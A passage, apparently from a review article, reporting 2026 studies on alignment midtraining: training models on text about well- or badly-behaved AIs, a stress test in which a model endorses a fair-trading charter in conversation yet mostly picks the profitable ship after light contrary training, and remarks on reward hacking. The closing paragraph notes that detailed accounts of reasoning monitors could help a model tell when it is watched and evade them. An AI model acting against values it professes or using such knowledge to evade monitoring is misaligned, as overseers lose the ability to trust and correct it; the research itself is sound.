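OpenAI repeated part of the study in March 2026, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, using a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one version on roughly 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AIs, another on a similar amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then used reinforcement learning to train all three to reason, without any safety training.

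On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. All three had similar average scores on tests that involved carrying out tasks. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making the model more familiar with the ways an AI can go wrong. If so, removing the bad examples could remove useful training data, but none of the three models had text about AI removed from its pretraining data.

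A larger test in September 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* by Baines, Bostock and colleagues, found that added documents were easy to override. The researchers taught models of up to 110 billion parameters about a fictional job assigning ships to trade routes. The documents described AIs that followed a fair-trading charter even when a cheaper ship was available. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable ship was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

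Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. In another experiment using reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but chose the more profitable ship. Keeping text about right and wrong in the corpus therefore doesn't ensure that a model will act on it once training rewards something else. This weakens the hope that a model trained on text about reward hacking will correct itself.

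The results on timing conflict. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short comments into about a tenth of their training documents. In each comment, an AI assistant reflected on the text in light of a constitution. Models trained on these comments from the start chose better in moral dilemmas than models trained on them only at the end. The advantage grew from about 4 points to 19 with a larger model and more data.

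Minder and colleagues left harmful pages in the corpus and added comments to them. Every model they trained with the comments resisted attempts to provoke harmful answers better than a model that hadn't been trained to predict the harmful pages. The pages weren't specifically about AI, so this is only indirect evidence about stories of hostile machines.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for narrower filtering. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for example, could help the model work out when they are watching. Such accounts are a more promising target than science fiction if filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities, because a model would need specific facts to evade a particular monitoring system. A model that can search the web might still find those facts after training.
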